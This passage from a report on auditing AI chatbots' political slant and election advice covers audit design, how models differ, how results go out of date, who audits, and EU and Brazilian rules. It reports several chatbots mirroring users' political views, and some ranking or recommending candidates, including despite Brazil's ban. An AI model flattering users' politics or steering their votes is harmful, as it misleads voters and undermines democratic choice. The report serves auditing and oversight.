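| Also three models instead of ten | 135,000 | 15,000 |
| Also a second language in only 25 countries | 101,250 | 11,250 |

Building the questions from reusable parts saves translators far more time. Amayuelas and colleagues combined just 118 short phrases per language (topics, aspects, sentence frames and stance words) into as many as 5,250 prompts. But one bad phrase affects many prompts, and fixed phrases fit together badly in languages such as Latvian, where a word's ending changes with its role in the sentence. A native speaker would still have to read a sample of the finished prompts.

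Auditors can also take the party positions from a voting advice application. The makers of Voksmonitor gave Liberties their draft questionnaire a week before the tests, when the public couldn't yet use the tool. In countries with such an application, a similar arrangement could replace most of the experts' work and leave more time for countries without one.

A staged audit may be the best use of a small budget. The first stage could ask three models 30 questions, each in five wordings, in one language per country and with no user cue. This would take 22,500 answers in total. The second stage could test all ten models, in two languages and with all three users, in ten countries with odd results or an upcoming election, adding 90,000 answers. Both stages together would need 5% of the answers in the full plan and 9,000 translated questions instead of 15,000.

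### Where testing fewer models would mislead

The argument for testing only a few models applies specifically to how slant varies by language. Models differ much more in how they mirror users. In Nogueira and colleagues' debates, some models mirrored their users on almost every topic and others on hardly any, so an auditor who tested three models could find almost any level of mirroring, depending on which three they chose.

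How often assistants give voting advice also varies by model. In January 2026, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) asked five assistants to recommend a Spanish party. ChatGPT did so in 43.2% of cases and Grok in 35.8%, while Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot almost always declined. An auditor who tested only the last three would have concluded that assistants hardly ever recommend a party to Spanish voters.

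New parties are another exception, because training cutoffs and the use of web search vary by developer. ChatGPT left Tisza out far more often than Gemini did, so the result for one would have been a poor guide to the other.

A model built for one country or language may not follow the shared pattern either. Jais and Silma, the Arabic models in Buyl and colleagues' study, gave some of the most unusual ratings of political figures. An auditor should include a local model that many people in the country use, even if that means dropping a famous American one.

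### How results go out of date

Audit results can go out of date quickly because developers can replace a chatbot's model at any time. In March 2026, Meta AI blocked ITS Rio's election questions and ranked no candidates. In May, ITS Rio asked nearly the same questions and found a ranking in every answer it assessed. Meta had switched to a new family of models in early April, which ITS Rio thinks may explain the change. Claude's share of answers with a ranking also rose, from 17% to 55%, while DeepSeek's fell from 73% to 36%. But these percentages are based on only 11 or 12 answers per chatbot in each round, so either change could be due to chance.

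Other findings have lasted longer. When Miyazaki and Hall repeated their Japanese test on the four most powerful models available in March 2026, they found the same pattern as in cheaper 2025 models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that most chatbots' scores on American political quizzes had not moved much in response to changes in Washington, although Grok's had. The link with press freedom that Waight and colleagues found was still present in GPT-5.5. An auditor therefore doesn't have to repeat the full test after each update. Asking thirty questions in five wordings each gives 150 answers, enough to reveal a large shift and show whether the full test is needed.

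When a chatbot uses live search, its answer can change even if the model doesn't. ITS Rio asked Perplexity for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, and Perplexity named the incumbent, Tarcísio de Freitas, citing a prediction market that gave him an 82.5% chance of winning. Those odds can change within hours, and the answer could change with them. An auditor who saves only the answer can't tell later whether the model or the web page changed.

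The candidates also change during a campaign. In April 2026, the news agency AFP asked three chatbots to name the best candidates for the Brazilian elections. ChatGPT named Freitas and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). By October, the presidential race was mainly between President Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the former president. In May, DeepSeek still listed Ronaldo Caiado, another presidential hopeful, under a party he had left. Brazilian candidacies become official only in August, so a test in March partly measures a chatbot's guesses about who will stand.

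Results from the developer interface may not apply to the app. As described earlier, ChatGPT refused some election prompts entered by hand but none sent through the interface. An auditor using the interface can also usually decide whether the model can search. Miyazaki and Hall used this to test one version of Grok that could search only the web and another that could also search X. In the app, the chatbot often decides whether to search, and the auditor may not be able to see why.

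**The effects of memory and location are the least well documented.** In one Dutch test, Gemini changed its voting advice partly because of earlier messages, which suggests that memory matters. Liberties used clean sessions and a Hungarian connection, and ITS Rio used new accounts and a fresh conversation for every question. These precautions make an audit easier to repeat but remove the conditions in which a regular user gets advice, and neither group varied them to measure their effect. Liberties also left out mobile phones. An auditor could ask some of the questions while connected from two different countries, or from both a new account and one with a month of political conversations, and report how the answers differ.

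A later auditor can work out why a result changed only if the first auditor recorded the date, model version, interface, search setting, account history and location. Without these details, even a simple comparison is hard to interpret. For example, Gemini almost never recommended a party in Spain in January 2026, but in March it recommended Fidesz to every Hungarian voter with that party's views. The difference could be due to the country, the prompt or a model update between the two tests.

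### Who does the auditing

No type of auditor combines good access to the models with independence and a reason to keep going after the election.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities | Mostly the same chatbots as any user | Independent of the companies, but part of the state | Permanent staff, for whom elections are a side task |
| Electoral courts and prosecutors | Can require companies to submit plans or information | Part of the state, and may be judging their own rules | Permanent, but busiest around elections |
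| National research centres | Public models and local expertise | Academics choose the methods, public money pays | Depends on the centre's funding |
| Civil society groups | Ordinary apps, often free versions | Independent of companies, but often campaigning for regulation | Depends on grants and volunteers |
| Universities | Developer interfaces and downloadable models | Usually high | Often ends with the paper |
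| Developers | Unreleased models, usage data and update dates | Low, because they test their own products | As long as the company wants to continue |

The Dutch data protection authority published its test early enough to warn voters, but the Danish researchers at CAISA published theirs only after the election. The Danish team had local resources that a foreign company would struggle to match, including political scientists from two Danish universities and the statements from two Danish elections. The University of Copenhagen quotes the lead researcher, Stephanie Brandl, as saying that the information behind the answers is hidden behind "a digital wall". Even thorough testing by a national centre may not reveal what the developer trained a model on.

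A civil society group can move quickly and repeat a test cheaply. ITS Rio planned rounds of testing throughout the campaign and kept the questions similar enough to compare. If 20 of Liberties' 24 member organisations across the EU each repeated the Hungarian test in their own country, they would collect only 4,000 answers in total, and two local coders could handle each country's 200. But Liberties states that its research supports its campaign to enforce EU law on AI companies, so readers should check that the method and the raw answers are public.

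Public bodies can give such audits more weight. *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica* (2026), an agreement signed by Brazil's federal prosecution service (MPF), includes a project called "Boca de GPT" and sets out plans for a method to systematically monitor ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and other tools. The MPF also placed ITS Rio's May report in the same case file. A small audit by an outside institute can therefore reach officials with much stronger powers, although 84 answers are a weak basis for legal action.

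A state auditor is a poor choice where the government controls the press. If chatbots describe such a government too favourably in its own language, its data protection authority has little reason to complain. A university abroad, working with local people who can stay anonymous, would be more credible. Developers could help by giving auditors advance notice of model updates and free access to the developer interface. Developers' own political tests centre on the United States, so they can't replace audits of other countries.

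### Where nobody tests regularly

Brazil had more audits in 2026 than most continents. ITS Rio and AFP tested chatbots in the spring. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that in August the campaign group Ekō published a test and the newspaper *Correio Braziliense* ran its own. *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (Mori, 2026) describes a study of how chatbots answer election requests, which the research centre InternetLab published in September. A survey by the university and think tank FGV followed in October. The six organisations asked overlapping questions about the same election, and a shared set of prompts would have made their results comparable.

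| Region | Known tests of election advice | Other political tests |
|---|---|---|
| Western and northern Europe | Netherlands, Denmark, Germany, Spain | Many |
| Central and eastern Europe | Hungary | Some, including Latvia in the 37-country audit |
| Latin America | Brazil (repeated), Ecuador (once) | Brazil, and Argentine identities |
| East Asia | Japan, with one follow-up | China, mainly on language and censorship |
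| South and Southeast Asia | None widely known | Pakistani languages, and Nepal, India and Vietnam in the 37-country audit |
| Africa | None widely known | Questionnaires in Swahili, Zulu and other languages |
| Middle East and Central Asia | None widely known | Arabic and Persian, and Turkmenistan in the 37-country audit |

A local newspaper or university may well have run a test that never became known abroad, so "none widely known" doesn't mean none exists. Even in the best-covered regions, most countries have had one audit or none, and only ITS Rio has published a series designed to continue through a campaign. Many of the languages with the least training text and the least reliable LLM judges are spoken in regions without known election audits. An auditor choosing ten countries for a detailed test would probably learn more from one in Africa and one in South Asia than from a fifth western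 European country.

### Europe's rules for very large search engines

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It was the first AI chatbot to get this status, Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million.

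ChatGPT's search function already had 120.4 million users in October 2025, but the Commission was still considering the harder question of whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued in February 2026 that it does, because services should be classified in law by what they are used for. The Commission reached the same conclusion six months later.

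From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to elections and public debate, and pay for independent audits. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many ChatGPT conversations involve no search, and that the chat function's legal status remains open. They suggest it could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. This could matter a great deal for voting advice. If ChatGPT left Tisza out because it answered from memory without searching, the error came from the chat function, which OpenAI may not have to assess.

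The designation also gives researchers new rights:

- **Article 40(4)** lets researchers who pass a vetting procedure request data to study systemic risks in the EU and to judge whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study Google's AI Overviews.
- **Article 40(12)** lets other researchers, including those at nonprofits, obtain whatever data is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Most conversations are private, so this may not amount to much.

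Under Article 40(4), an auditor could ask how often ChatGPT searches before it answers an election question in Hungarian, and on which dates OpenAI changed the model. Vermeulen and Lemoine don't discuss such a request, but the auditor would learn things that can't be learned from outside testing. The law is less useful to a researcher studying Nepal, because the risks being studied have to concern the EU.

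The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves. According to Simon, its main relevant duty is that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harm, including harm to democratic processes. The Act also treats systems meant to influence voting as high-risk, but general chatbots aren't built to do that. Neither law specifies how much slant is too much, which questions to ask or which countries to test. Unless regulators ask for more, a developer could meet its duty to assess risks with an English-language test and a few translated examples.

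### Brazil's ban on recommending candidates

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) chose a stricter and simpler rule. Its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), approved unanimously on 2 March, forbids companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even when a user asks. It also forbids them from expressing opinions, indicating an electoral preference or favouring anyone politically, directly or indirectly. Companies must submit compliance plans with deadlines and measurable indicators. The court issued the order regulating these plans on 27 July, about ten weeks before the first round of voting (TSE, 2026).

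ITS Rio audited chatbots once before the ban and once after it, and the average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78%. Meta AI's rise from 0% to 100% accounts for the whole increase, as the average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The ban may have had a small effect or none. Asking the same chatbots about an election in a country without a ban would help separate the ban's effect from that of model updates.

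The figures also depend on what counts as ranking. ITS Rio counted any ordering, by any criterion, because no settled case law defined ranking more narrowly. On this reading, a chatbot that declines to pick a candidate still breaks the rule if it then lists the names by their standing in the polls. Some answers went further. When asked about crime, for example, Grok told the user to consider Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence in a state.

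On 2 September, the disinformation unit of Brazil's electoral court (TSE) told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to recommend candidates, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). The article contrasts this with a less favourable study of eight chatbots. The prosecutors were investigating the technology companies and had asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms (Jornal de Brasília, *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*, 2026). The assessments may differ because the court and its critics used different definitions, or because the chatbots became more cautious after May.

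*IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports that chatbots in FGV's survey avoided telling people how to vote, but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz cautions that this isn't a sign of political preference. Lula was the president and led many polls, which could easily explain the order. A strict judge might still call it prioritising, so the verdict depends on how that term is defined. Listing the candidates in random order would remove the doubt, and listing all of them would help the minor candidates, who were mentioned by few chatbots in ITS Rio's findings.

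The ban covers voting advice much better than it covers slant or mirroring on issues. A chatbot could support a tax on large fortunes when talking to left-wing users and oppose it when talking to right-wing users, without ever naming a candidate. The words "directly or indirectly" might cover this, but a court would have to link an answer about tax to an advantage for a candidate.

### Liberties' proposals and the replies

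Liberties doesn't ask for a complete ban. Simon would let a chatbot advise individual voters only if its answers were highly accurate and consistent, and its provider was accountable and open about the method. Chatbots should instead send users to official election websites and trusted voting aids. Regulators should close the gap between the DSA and the AI Act, and treat chatbots that can influence votes as "democratic-impact systems" with their own safeguards.

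Simon's article includes no reply from OpenAI or Google. Among other demands, Liberties called in April for both ChatGPT and Gemini to count as very large search engines. In August the Commission designated only ChatGPT. It had been considering this since the previous autumn, so the Hungarian audit may have had little influence on the decision.

The proposed standard would need numbers before a regulator could apply it. One possible test would require a chatbot to match each party's voters at least as well as the country's voting advice application does, over 50 or more answers per party and with no party far below the rest. The proposal to refer users elsewhere is easier to carry out, and Gemini was already moving in that direction in Brazil, where the share of its answers that mentioned official sources rose from 8% in March to 58% in May. Most of those answers still ranked the candidates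 before mentioning the sources. In a country without a voting aid, a referral can give voters the list of parties, but they must still work out which one shares their views.
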